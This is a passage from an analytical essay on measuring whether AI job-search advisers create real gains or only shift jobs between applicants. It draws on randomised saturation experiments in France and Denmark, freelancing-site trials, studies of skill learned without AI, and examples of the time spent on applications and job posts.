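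The 2023 working paper by van Inwegen (now Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton reports results for people who completed a profile and got the site's approval. In their first month, 3.1 per cent of those without the software found work, compared with 3.3 per cent of those with it. That is a relative increase of 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 per cent), or about 240 more people with work among the roughly 97,000 who had the software.

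These freelancers mostly do short jobs, so retention would be a weak measure of fit. The researchers looked at pay and employers' ratings instead. People with the software earned an average of $18.62 an hour, and people without it earned $17.17. The 8.4 per cent difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The journal version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* reports a difference of 10 per cent.

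Higher pay may mean an employer expects more from a worker, but it also depends on bargaining power. *Firm Dynamics, On-the-Job Search* models pay as a bargain between worker and firm in one case, and as the result of firms matching rival offers in another. Either way, someone with a good alternative can earn more for the same work. The man who negotiated an extra £2,000 for a job he had already won was no better matched to it afterwards. Bargaining doesn't seem to explain the freelancers' pay, since both groups asked for about $24 an hour on average.

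Different people may also have been hired. Only people with jobs have wages to compare, and van Inwegen and colleagues warn that a change in who got hired might explain the entire pay difference. For every 100 people who found work without the software, about 108 did with it. If 100 of those 108 averaged the same pay as the people hired without it, the other eight would have to earn about $37 an hour to raise the average from $17.17 to $18.62. New freelancers who only just got hired seem unlikely to earn twice as much as the rest. But the software may also have changed who the 100 were or what they earned, or much of the difference may be chance.

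Employers rated the two groups almost the same, averaging 8.835 out of ten for workers without the software and 8.84 for those with it. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that ratings on such sites tend to become inflated over time. If employers give nearly everyone a nine or a ten, it's hard to tell from a rating who was a good match. These ratings were private, though, so employers had less reason to be polite.

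The average also tells us little about how good the extra hires were. The standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from worker to worker, was 2.34 points. If the eight extra people in every 108 had been a full standard deviation worse than the rest, the average rating would have dropped by 0.17 points. The margin of error is about 0.14 points either way, so the researchers would probably have noticed. If the eight had been only a fifth of a standard deviation worse, the average would have dropped by 0.035 points, far too little to detect. The working paper's introduction claims an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small, but its more detailed calculation rules out only a difference close to a full standard deviation.

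Wiles and colleagues asked why good writing helps people get hired. Employers might treat it as a sign of ability, in which case the software would fool them into hiring weaker workers. Or clear writing might make it easier to see what an applicant can do. The ratings are evidence for the second explanation and against the idea that the software badly misled employers. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) similarly found no evidence that job completion changed after the freelancing site Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters.

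But we would also expect employers to be equally satisfied if the software moved some people ahead of others who were just as good. A gain from better sorting should make the new matches better than the old ones, and the ratings show no sign of that. The higher pay could be a sign of better matches, but pay can rise without any increase in total output, even when employers have made no mistakes.

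The model in the working paper shows how. Suppose half of all workers produce 20 an hour and half produce 10, wherever they work. If employers can't tell them apart, they pay everyone 15. If clearer résumés then reveal who is who, the better workers get 20 and the others get 10. Employers get what they pay for either way, so they are equally satisfied, and total output hasn't changed. The better workers' extra 5 comes from the other workers' pay. In this model, better résumés can make people better off overall only by reducing the total effort spent writing them, and that effort may not fall, because more people may make the effort when writing is easier.

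The model doesn't let people produce more in some jobs than in others, so it leaves out the source of any gain from sorting. The trial couldn't measure how many jobs the newcomers took from other freelancers. Van Inwegen and colleagues expect the number to be small, and think this displacement might be welcome if it affected established freelancers, since newcomers find it especially hard to get started.

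### Two workers and two jobs

The main problem with this approach is that it follows only the person who got the job, and better measures of that person's match would not solve it. Suppose we could measure productivity perfectly. Worker A produces 10 in job 1 and 6 in job 2. Worker B produces 9 in job 1 and 7 in job 2. At first B has job 1 and A has job 2, so the total is 15. Advice helps A win job 1, B moves to job 2, and the total rises to 17. But if B produces only 5 in job 2, the total stays at 15, even though A's match is just as good.

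| | Before the advice | After, if B produces 7 in job 2 | After, if B produces 5 in job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | B produces 9 | A produces 10 | A produces 10 |
| Job 2 | A produces 6 | B produces 7 | B produces 5 |
| Total | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| Change for A | | +4 | +4 |
| Change for B | | −2 | −4 |

A's gain is 4 in both cases. In the middle column, 2 of the 4 is a sorting gain and 2 is positional, while in the last column all 4 is positional. We can't tell the two cases apart by following only A, however long we do so and however accurately we measure A's work, because any increase in A's time or earnings in job 1 would be the same in both.

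Asking the employer who hired A doesn't help either. Its worker used to produce 9 and now produces 10, so it would rate A slightly better than B whether or not the total had risen. The employer A left could tell the difference, because output in job 2 goes from 6 to 7 if the total rose and from 6 to 5 if it didn't. But an adviser has no obvious reason to ask an employer its client has just left.

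As with Ana and Ben, the change in the total is one person's gain minus the other's loss:

(A in job 1 − A in job 2) − (B in job 1 − B in job 2)

Following A fills in only the first bracket.

### Data on the person who missed out

To fill in the second bracket, we would have to know who B is and how B got on afterwards, including any time without work. An employer's ranked shortlist might identify B, since the next person on it would probably have got the job if A hadn't. If B finds nothing and job 2 stays empty, the total falls from 15 to 10, even though A's match has improved as much as before.

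We would also need to know how well B would have done in job 1. In the example, B held the job first, so the employer has a record. In most contests for a vacancy, the runner-up never does the job, so researchers have to estimate how well that person would have done. If they assign advice at random, they can look at similar contests in which nobody had advice and people like B won.

The measures must be in units that we can add and subtract. Output and pay are, at least roughly. Length of stay isn't, because six more months in a job for A and six fewer for B cancel out only if a month is worth the same in both matches. We also can't meaningfully add one employer's rating of nine out of ten for A to another employer's rating of eight for B.

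Existing records contain some of this information. The data that Hoffman and colleagues used include the test ratings of applicants who weren't hired, but not what happened to them next. A freelancing site can see who applied for a job, who won it, and what the others went on to earn on the site, but it would lose track of people who found work elsewhere. A government could follow more of them by linking applications to tax records, though these show pay and not productivity.

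If B then gets a job that C would have had, we need the same information about C, and about whoever C displaces. The chain ends when someone fills a job that would have stayed vacant or is left without one.

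## Scoring advice by placement across a whole market

If we can count everyone in that chain, we don't need to find out who B and C are. If A was out of work at the start and C is left without a job at the end, the number of people in work is the same as before. If C instead fills a job that would have stayed vacant, the number has risen by one.

Advice can be scored by the share of all job seekers in a market who find work, whether or not they had the advice. This share stays the same when one job seeker gets a job that would otherwise have gone to another, so the score doesn't count that as a gain. The approach suits a ministry, which has duties to all job seekers.

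The total also gives every job the same weight, whoever gets it. Moving a job to someone who has been out of work for five years adds nothing to the total, although Belot and colleagues would see that as a large gain. A ministry that agrees with them can calculate separate placement rates for the long-term unemployed and everyone else, and decide how to weigh the two rates.

### Two-stage experiments

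To judge a placement rate like Town A's, researchers need similar markets where nobody has the advice. The standard way to get them is a two-stage experiment like the one Hudgens and Halloran described.

The researchers first divide a country into markets that compete with one another as little as possible, such as towns too far apart for commuting. They then randomly assign each market a saturation, which is the share of its job seekers who will get advice: none, a quarter, half or all. A second random draw within each market decides which job seekers get it. The researchers then follow everyone in every market, whether or not they got advice.

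The first draw matters as much as the second. If agencies could choose how widely to offer advice, those in depressed towns might offer it to everyone, and we would blame the advice for the lack of jobs. Baird, Bohren, McIntosh and Özler analyse this kind of experiment, which they call a randomised saturation design, in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2018).

Suppose researchers run one in 50 towns, with ten towns at each of five saturations, and get these made-up results:

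| Share of job seekers advised | Advised people who find work | Unadvised people who find work | Everyone who finds work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 40% | 40% |
| 25% | 50% | 38% | 41% |
| 50% | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| 75% | 46% | 34% | 43% |
| 100% | 44% | | 44% |

Each quantity from the notation corresponds to a different comparison:

- The direct effect is the gap between advised and unadvised people in the same row, which is 12 points at every saturation where both groups exist.
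- The spillover on unadvised people is the change down their column from the top row. At 50 per cent saturation it is −4 points.
- The spillover on advised people is the change down theirs. It is −6 points between 25 per cent saturation and 100 per cent.
- The market-level effect is the last column minus 40. In the bottom row, this is the full-uptake effect of 4 points.

An ordinary trial in any of the towns with both groups would find a gain of 12 points, three times what the country would gain by advising everyone.

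The table doesn't show how someone would do if they were the only person with advice. The advised column falls by two points for every extra 25 per cent of people with advice, so the researchers can estimate 52 per cent by extending the line back to zero, but they have to assume it stays straight. Without the untreated towns, they would have to estimate the 40 per cent in the same way, and every market-level effect would depend on that estimate.

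We can also calculate a displacement rate from the table, but it can mislead. With half the people advised, every 100 job seekers include 50 advised people, who find 24 jobs instead of 20, and 50 unadvised people, who find 18 instead of 20. Two jobs lost for four gained is a displacement rate of 0.5. At 75 per cent saturation, the advised people gain 4.5 jobs and the others lose 1.5, so the rate is a third. The rate is lower because more of the competitors now have advice, and their losses reduce the advised group's gain before we do the division, not because advice has become less harmful to competitors. It's therefore safer to compare the total number of jobs found.

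### Job placement help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which tested job-search help for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets, such as cities, in France. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers to receive help in each market at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, then randomly chose who would receive it.

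Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit, even though unemployed young people in it were significantly more likely after eight months to have found a stable job than those outside it. They found that these gains came partly at the expense of eligible people who didn't get the help. Comparing only the two groups' results would have made the programme look successful.

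These losses were greater in weak labour markets, and in markets where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. This makes sense because when vacancies are scarce, a job that one person gets is more likely to be one that somebody else would have found, and graduates compete more closely with each other than with bricklayers. The same help could therefore have a respectable market-level effect in a booming city and almost none in a depressed one, even if recipients did equally well compared with their neighbours in both places.

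The gains were also temporary. This can happen when help gets people into jobs sooner without changing who eventually gets one. If an advised person starts work in March and a similar unadvised person starts in September, a count in June will show a gap that is gone by December. The six extra months of work and pay are still worth having, unless someone else lost them. The total number of months that everyone in the market spends in work is a better measure than the placement rate on a single date.

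Altmann and colleagues cite two other studies of job search assistance in which people who didn't get help also lost out. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) examined an earlier Danish programme for unemployed people. After the programme began, non-participants in the regions that had it found jobs more slowly, relative to people in other regions. Gautier and colleagues' model of the labour market implied that expanding the programme would do more harm than good, although a standard cost-benefit analysis of the trial favoured it. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-stage experiment in Sweden, in which assistance reduced unemployment among the people who received it and increased it among those who didn't.

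### Online advice in Denmark

The Danish experiment on online advice had a different result. Altmann and colleagues ran it on the public employment service's website, which everyone on unemployment benefit must visit at least once a week. They included all 92,098 people receiving the benefit on 17 March 2019.

Some of these people saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had said they wanted. Others saw up to three alternative occupations, which the researchers chose based on the moves between occupations that unemployed Danes had most often made in earlier years. Someone looking for work as a canteen manager might see "chef", for example. A third group saw both kinds of advice, and the comparison group saw only general information about the website.

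Denmark has 98 municipalities. In ten of them nobody got advice, in 44 each person had a 60 per cent chance of getting it, and in the other 44 the chance was 90 per cent. The researchers used official records to follow everyone's jobs, hours and earnings for a year.

They first compared everyone who received advice with everyone who didn't, as an ordinary trial would. None of the three kinds of advice detectably changed the chance of finding a job. Over the year, vacancy information raised hours worked by 2.2 per cent and earnings by 1.9 per cent. Occupational suggestions raised earnings by 2.4 per cent in the first six months, but the effect was no longer detectable after twelve months. Giving people both had no detectable effect.

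The gains were much larger where fewer people had advice. Because people look for work outside their own municipality, the researchers measured saturation as the share of job seekers with advice in a person's municipality and those bordering it. Where saturation was 50 per cent or less, people who saw vacancy information or suggestions worked about 9.5 per cent more hours than unadvised people and earned about 8.5 per cent more. Between 50 and 75 per cent, only vacancy information had a detectable effect, adding about 2 per cent to earnings. Above 75 per cent, advised people did no better than unadvised people.

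These figures come from the 2022 working paper, and Altmann and colleagues gave the same range, 8.5 to 9.5 per cent, in a January 2023 version. In a shorter summary for IZA World of Labor, they put the gains at more than 5 per cent. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a study of high school admissions in New York, cites a 2026 version of the Danish study for the same finding that gains shrink as more people get advice.

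#### Earnings across the whole market

The researchers also fitted straight lines to their results, which we can use to estimate the effect on everybody. In their equation, a lone advised person gains α, an unadvised person gains βs at saturation s, and an advised person gains α + (β + γ)s. We get the market-level effect by weighting the two groups by their size:

s[α + (β + γ)s] + (1 − s)βs = (α + β)s + γs²

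For earnings over the year, averaging the estimates for the three kinds of advice makes α about 17,400 Danish kroner and γ about −24,100, while β is about 7,900. The average person in the experiment earned 146,200 kroner. The equation then gives these results, compared with a market where nobody has advice:

| Share advised | Gain to advised people | Gain to unadvised people | Gap between them | Average gain for everyone |
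|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,300 | 2,000 | 11,300 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 9,300 | 4,000 | 5,300 | 6,600 |
| 75% | 5,200 | 5,900 | −700 | 5,400 |
| 100% | 1,100 | | | 1,100 |

When 75 per cent of job seekers have the advice, they earn slightly less than their unadvised neighbours, so an ordinary trial would make the advice look useless. Yet the average person earns 5,400 kroner more than if nobody had it, a rise of nearly 4 per cent. The average gain is greatest when about half of job seekers have the advice, and it mostly disappears when everyone does.

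The middle rows depend heavily on the gains to unadvised people, which were significant only at the 10 per cent level. If those gains are zero, the average gain at 75 per cent saturation is about zero too. No part of Denmark had a saturation above 91 per cent, so the bottom row also assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the data.

#### Why the gains shrink

Altmann and colleagues think advised people competed for the same jobs because those with similar job search profiles received similar advice. Suppose two occupations have 20 vacancies each, and 60 people apply in the first and 40 in the second. If advice moves ten people from the first to the second, both have 50 applicants. If it moves 20, the first has 40 applicants and the second has 60, so the second is now as crowded as the first was.

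Data on job applications support this explanation. In areas where few people had advice, those who had it applied to occupations with less competition than the unadvised did. As the share of people with advice rose, this advantage disappeared, and unadvised people faced fewer rivals in the occupations they applied to. The differences were smaller for applications over the whole year, perhaps because people noticed the crowding and applied to other occupations.

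One reason for caution about the large gains at low saturation is that they come from a small part of the experiment. Everyone with advice lived in a municipality where about 60 or 90 per cent of job seekers had it, so the area around them could have a saturation below 50 per cent only if it included one of the ten untreated municipalities. Just 10,746 people lived in low-saturation areas, and many of them had no advice.

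A gain of nearly a tenth in working hours also seems large for such a small change in behaviour. People who saw suggestions sent about 27.1 per cent of their applications to suggested occupations, compared with 26.5 per cent in the comparison group. People may have applied for jobs without registering the applications on the website, or become more selective within an occupation. The gains may also be partly luck, though the researchers checked whether the low-saturation areas were simply better places to look for work. They detected no differences in later jobs or earnings among people who had been unemployed there a year before the experiment.

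### Losses among advised and unadvised people

An ordinary trial could err in opposite directions in the French and Danish cases. If the losses fall on unadvised people, as in France, the trial overstates the gain, as it would in Town A. If they fall on other advised people, as in Denmark, the trial can miss a real benefit. Suppose 40 per cent of job seekers find work when nobody has advice, and the only person with advice would have a 48 per cent chance of finding work. Once half the market has advice, perhaps 40 per cent of advised and unadvised people alike find work. The trial would show no gain, and a ministry might scrap advice that works well when few people have it.

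The kind of help may explain the difference. Personal help with a job search may make someone a stronger competitor for jobs that similar people already want, which hurts those without help. The Danish website mainly affected where people applied, so advised people competed with one another and left everyone else with less competition. This is only a guess, since the two programmes also served different people in different countries. An AI adviser could have both effects if it sent many users to the same occupation and then helped each one write a stronger application.

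The Danish pattern should worry anyone planning to expand a successful pilot. In Belot and colleagues' British trial of automated advice for long-term unemployed people, those who got suggestions found more jobs in the suggested occupations. If every long-term unemployed person in the area received similar suggestions, they might crowd into those occupations as Danish job seekers did. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* cites similar crowding from information and recommendation tools in Chile's school choice system.

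Software that recommends individual vacancies can make the problem worse. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), a study of job recommender systems, describes a method that ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker, and warns that this may send many people to the same vacancy. A possible remedy is to choose everyone's recommendations together and limit how often each vacancy appears. Some people would then see a vacancy that suits them slightly less but has fewer applicants. This would lower a score based only on how well each recommendation fits its user, but it could raise the placement rate across the whole market.

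Altmann and colleagues suggest offering each kind of advice only to the people who benefit most. At low saturation, occupational suggestions raised working hours about four times as much for people whose chosen occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for people with better prospects. Vacancy information added 116 working hours over the year for people unemployed longer than the median of 109 days, but only 29 for the rest. Limiting the advice this way would also keep saturation down. The market might gain more overall, even though the adviser would have fewer successful clients.

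### Borders between markets

A two-stage experiment needs markets that don't affect one another, but real labour markets overlap. Suppose two neighbouring towns have 100 job seekers each, and 40 in each town would find work without advice. Researchers introduce advice in one town, and its residents win two jobs that people in the other would have had, so 42 find work in the advised town and 38 in the other. Comparing the towns makes it look as if the advice added four jobs, but it added none overall. The error is twice the number of jobs that moved, because each one raises the advised town's total and lowers the other's.

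Altmann and colleagues partly dealt with this by including bordering municipalities in their measure of saturation. The lowest saturation anywhere was 10 per cent, so even the untreated municipalities had some exposure. But their measure treats all job seekers in bordering municipalities as equally close competition and anyone further away as no competition. A nurse near a fast railway line may compete with people three municipalities away and hardly at all with people next door.

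Using larger areas reduces spillover between markets but leaves fewer markets to compare. For some work no area is large enough, because a freelance designer who works online, for example, may compete with people on several continents. Researchers could divide the market by occupation instead, but then advice to change occupation would move people from one market to another.

### The number of markets an experiment needs

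These experiments also need many markets. Suppose the usual placement rate is 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points from town to town, and advising everyone would raise it by 2 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 98 towns with advice and 98 without, which is twice the number of municipalities in Denmark. An ordinary trial comparing individuals could detect a 2-point difference with about 9,500 people in each group, which one large city might provide.

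Following more people in each town doesn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between towns. Adjusting for each town's earlier placement rate helps more. If that halves the standard deviation, about 25 towns in each group would be enough.

To measure spillovers, researchers have to spread their markets over several saturations, which leaves fewer markets at each. The French experiment's 235 markets, if divided equally, would come to 47 at each saturation. Baird and colleagues show that a design that reveals more about spillovers unavoidably has less power to detect the average effect of treatment. A finding of "very little net benefit" may therefore be compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss.

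The problem is worse when an adviser has few users. If it reaches one job seeker in ten, raises their chance of finding work by 5 points and displaces nobody, the town's placement rate rises by only half a point. With the original standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need more than 1,500 towns in each group to detect that increase. So a new AI adviser is very unlikely to get a usable score this way until it is popular, and by then its developer may have no untreated markets left.

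### Advisers that everyone can already use

The Danish researchers could keep ten municipalities untreated because the employment service controlled what each person saw on its website. A company that releases an AI adviser to a whole country on the same day has no untreated areas for comparison. It can still withhold a new feature from randomly chosen users, but this only measures the gap between users with and without the feature, which, as we have seen, can be larger or smaller than the real gain.

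Launching the adviser in randomly chosen regions first would solve this until the other regions got it. They would have to wait long enough for people to find jobs and for any temporary gains to fade. A company might not want to give rivals a year's head start in half the country, but a government paying for the adviser could require the delay in the contract.

Even then, people in the waiting regions could use other AI tools, and ZipRecruiter's survey suggests that most job seekers already do. An experiment today would therefore compare markets where most people have some AI advice with markets where they have a little more. If researchers gave free subscriptions to people in randomly chosen towns and raised AI use from 70 to 90 per cent, they would learn only about the effect of that increase. On the Danish estimates, average earnings rise as saturation goes from zero to 50 per cent and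 fall as it goes from 70 to 90, so the experiment could show a loss even though people were better off than with no advice.

### Differences between jobs

A placement rate counts all jobs equally, so it misses gains like Ana and Ben's, which come from matching people to jobs that suit them better. Advice could also raise the rate by persuading skilled people to take the first job available, even if it is a poor match.

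It helps to measure hours and earnings for everyone in the market, because a placement rate doesn't show who started earlier or moved from part-time to full-time work. In Danish areas with low saturation, people who saw one of the two kinds of advice were 3.4 to 4.4 percentage points more likely to find a job within the year, a rise of 4 to 6 per cent on the average of 79 per cent. Their hours rose by about 9.5 per cent, so a placement rate would have recorded only about half of the improvement.

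Total earnings still differ from total value. They can rise through transfers from employers, such as better-negotiated salaries, and counting more job seekers won't reveal this. Earnings also leave out what people like about their work apart from the pay, so the advice will look like it failed when someone accepts slightly less money to do a job they enjoy.

Placement rates and earnings don't measure how much work went into getting the jobs, so advice that halves the time people spend searching can score the same as advice that doubles it. The Danish records don't show whether the advice saved people time, because people on unemployment benefit had to register about two applications a week whatever advice they saw. Altmann and colleagues also caution that these registrations may not capture everything people did to find work.

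## Scoring advice by skills learned and search effort saved

The Danish researchers could have asked some job seekers to keep a diary of the hours they spent searching. They could also have tested whether the advice taught people anything. Learning a skill and saving time are absolute gains, and measuring them directly avoids inferring them from who got a job.

Skills learned and search effort saved count as gains even for people who don't win a contest. A rejected applicant may have learned as much about building an argument as an admitted one, but an outcome score counts the rejection as a failure. A skills test is also quick and cheap, and it doesn't need untreated towns, because one person's mark on a fixed scale doesn't lower anyone else's.

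### Testing people without the AI

An applicant whose personal statement improved because a chatbot rewrote it may be no better at writing the next one alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates the work people produce with AI from their unassisted capability, which is what they can later do on new problems without AI. If K₀ is that capability before someone uses the AI and K₁ is that capability afterwards, the skill gained is K₁ − K₀.

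People also improve through practice alone, so the test needs a comparison group. If AI users go from 50 marks to 58 and similar people without AI go from 50 to 62, the AI users have learned something, but they would have scored 4 marks higher without the AI.

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. PsyPost reports that some students had only their textbooks and notes, while others had a program that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. According to Fan, students with the program scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without it. A third group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, scored 127 per cent higher in practice, but their exam scores were not detectably different from the textbook group's.

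Much shorter sessions can have a similar effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help until the last three problems, when the researchers removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, and the comparison group 74 per cent.

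That comparison was not quite fair. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. This excluded about 3 per cent of the AI group and 26 per cent of the comparison group. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent but was still statistically significant. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some of this gap may come from people giving up sooner rather than knowing less.

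In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group. But people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison wasn't randomised.

People may not notice that they have learned little. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds. Players with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those without, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds played without AI. Yet they rated their success in those later rounds more highly than the comparison group rated its own. A developer who asks users whether they have learned something may therefore overestimate their learning.

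### When AI help does teach

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that AI can improve the skill most relevant to job applications. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. People then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, practised without it, or did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

Those who had practised with the AI wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone. The advantage was about as large a day later. The AI group had also spent slightly less time practising and typed about a quarter as much.

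A further experiment suggests that people learned from the tool's examples. Those who read an AI-revised letter, without practising any further, improved as much as those who practised with the tool. A well-written letter shows a reader what to do next time, whereas the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it. The test also suited the tool, because the researchers marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied.

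In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay under supervision. These students also scored higher on a test without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations according to Fan, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

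Because of these differences, researchers have to test an adviser in the form that people use. The Turkish trial is especially useful because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two versions of the program.

The timing and supervision of the test matter too. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) with a surprise test after 45 days, in which chatbot users scored 11 percentage points below people who had studied traditionally. An unsupervised test may measure the AI's performance again instead of what the person learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, who estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. The study was not randomised, but anyone who looked only at the homework scores would have concluded that students learned more with AI.

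A test should allow AI when the job will provide it, just as a fair test of an accountant allows a calculator. But testing without AI makes sense when people may later have to explain the work on their own, as an applicant might with an AI-written letter in an interview, or an employee with a report in a meeting. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) includes a test of this kind. After a work task that some participants did with AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem, without AI, as if their boss had not yet read their email.

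### Skills that pay off through rank

Lira and colleagues also showed people pairs of cover letters and asked which one would make them more likely to offer an interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for people who had practised alone and 47 per cent for those who had not practised.

People who practise with the AI gain a real skill, but it helps them win more comparisons only if their letters improve more than other people's. Each comparison has one winner, so if everyone practised with the AI, they would still win half the time on average, however much their letters improved.

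Economists have long argued about a similar question in education. *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable* (Huntington-Klein, 2018) sets out two main explanations for why education raises earnings. The human capital view is that education makes people more able, so employers pay them more. On the signalling view, education lets people who were already able show their ability to employers.

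The explanations imply different things about the private return to education, which is the gain to the educated person, and the social return, which is the total effect on everybody. Suppose a new course, like the clearer résumés in the earlier model, only reveals which workers are more productive. Half the workers produce £30,000 a year and half £20,000, and without the course they all earn £25,000. The course costs the more productive workers £4,000 each in time and fees, and the others £12,000 each because they find it harder.

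If employers pay £30,000 to people with the certificate and £20,000 to people without it, only the more productive workers take the course. Counting just one year, the extra £10,000 justifies the £4,000 the course costs them, but not the £12,000 it would cost the others. Compared with a wage of £25,000 for everyone, each worker who takes the course gains £1,000 after costs, and each of the others loses £5,000. Total output is unchanged, and society has spent £4,000 on every certificate.

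Suppose instead that everyone produces £20,000 and the course raises a graduate's output to £30,000. Graduates again earn £10,000 more than other people, but this time society gains £6,000 per graduate after the £4,000 cost.

Assigning the course at random would not tell them apart either. Marginal Revolution's *When are signaling and human capital theories of education observationally equivalent?* (2011) points out that someone who gets more education by chance will earn more, but this could be because they learned more or because employers group them with more productive people. The post discusses a thought experiment by the economist Bryan Caplan, in which a high school graduate gets a fake Harvard diploma and transcript. At least until his employer found out what he could do, his extra pay would come from the signal, since he learned nothing at Harvard.

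Huntington-Klein argues that data cannot settle how much each explanation contributes. One obstacle is that a skill and a signal may each be worth more with the other. Marginal Revolution's *Some dangers in estimating signaling and human capital premia* (2013) gives the example of someone who has to learn to read and write to signal effectively. Suppose writing skill alone adds £1,000 to a person's pay, a certificate alone adds £2,000, and the two together add £10,000. Someone with both would lose £8,000 without the skill and £9,000 without the certificate. These losses total £17,000, which is more than the £10,000 gain, so there is no single correct way to divide that gain between the skill and the certificate.

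An unassisted test helps with part of this problem because it shows whether people learned anything, but it doesn't show whether they use what they learned. Econlib (2012) quotes teaching notes in which the MIT economist David Autor observes that consulting firms hire many MIT students despite having no use for their engineering or computer science. These students would do well on a test of those subjects, but their scores would be little evidence of what the subjects add to their work. Similarly, people whom an adviser taught to write excellent cover letters could do well on a writing test but use the letters to get jobs that involve no writing.

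It would help to follow up the people who learned the skill but did not get the job they wanted. If they use the skill in the work they end up doing, that part of the gain doesn't depend on displacing anyone.

### Measuring search effort

Saving time can be an absolute gain even when the number of places is fixed. If all 90 applicants to the school spend five hours less on their applications and the same 30 get in, none of them is worse off.

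Researchers can measure search effort in a labour market in several ways:

- Hours per hire is the total time that job seekers and employers spend on searching, applying and choosing, divided by the number of hires.
- Applications per hire is the total number of applications divided by the number of hires. Websites can count applications easily, but the count treats one that took five minutes the same as one that took five hours.
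- Time to fill a vacancy is the number of days between advertising a job and someone accepting it. It shows how long the work goes undone, but it leaves out jobs that nobody ever fills, and an employer can shorten it by taking the first passable applicant.

Hours per hire is the most useful measure for judging advice, if it counts both applicants' and employers' time. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs. Each person sends ten applications, spending an hour on each, and employers spend six minutes reading each one. An AI adviser then cuts the writing time to 15 minutes per application, so people send more of them.

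| | Applications per person | Job seekers' hours | Employers' hours | Applications per hire | Hours per hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| With AI, moderate increase | 20 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 35 |
| With AI, large increase | 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 70 |

The adviser saves 45 minutes per application in both lower rows, but in the last row job seekers use all the saved time to send more applications. Employers then spend four times as long reading, and hours per hire rise from 55 to 70. In this example, the AI saves time overall only if people send fewer than about 31 applications each. An applicant has little reason to stop there, because each extra application improves their chances and an employer has to spend the time reading it.

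### How many applications employers receive

Cui and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45 per cent in a year. Joveo, a recruitment software company, reported in 2026 that the largest rise in applications per job in its data was ninefold, between November 2022 and 2025. Employers still had trouble finding applicants for jobs that required a licence and a particular location.

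It is hard to say how much of this comes from AI, because applications per job also rise when there are fewer vacancies or when a website offers one-click applications. Josh Millet, who runs the hiring-test company Criteria, told Fortune (2026) that AI tools had largely caused the surge in applications and that hiring teams were spending more time reviewing them. His company sells an alternative to reading résumés, so he has an interest in saying so.

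These figures show that the worry in the last row of the table is realistic, but they can't establish that total search effort has risen. We would also need to know how long people now spend on each application and how much of the reading employers have handed over to software.

### AI-written drafts of job posts

Employers can shift work onto job seekers in the same way. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) reports an experiment with 181,962 employers who were about to advertise their first job on an online freelancing site in June and July 2023. The researchers offered a random subset help from a language model. An employer who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and the model wrote a full post for the employer to edit. Employers who got the offer used it for about three quarters of their posts.

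| | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who posted a job | 24.8% | 30.4% |
| Average time spent writing a post | 8.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Average applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Posts that led to a hire | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Employers who hired someone | 4.8% | 4.8% |

For every 1,000 employers, the offer led to 56 more posts but no additional hires. Either none of the extra posts led to a hire, or the AI made some of the other posts less likely to lead to one.

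Wiles and Horton think both the extra employers and the quality of the posts contributed. Some of the extra posts came from employers who had less to gain from hiring and so were less likely to hire anyone. Wiles said in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* that some of these employers only wanted to see who was available.

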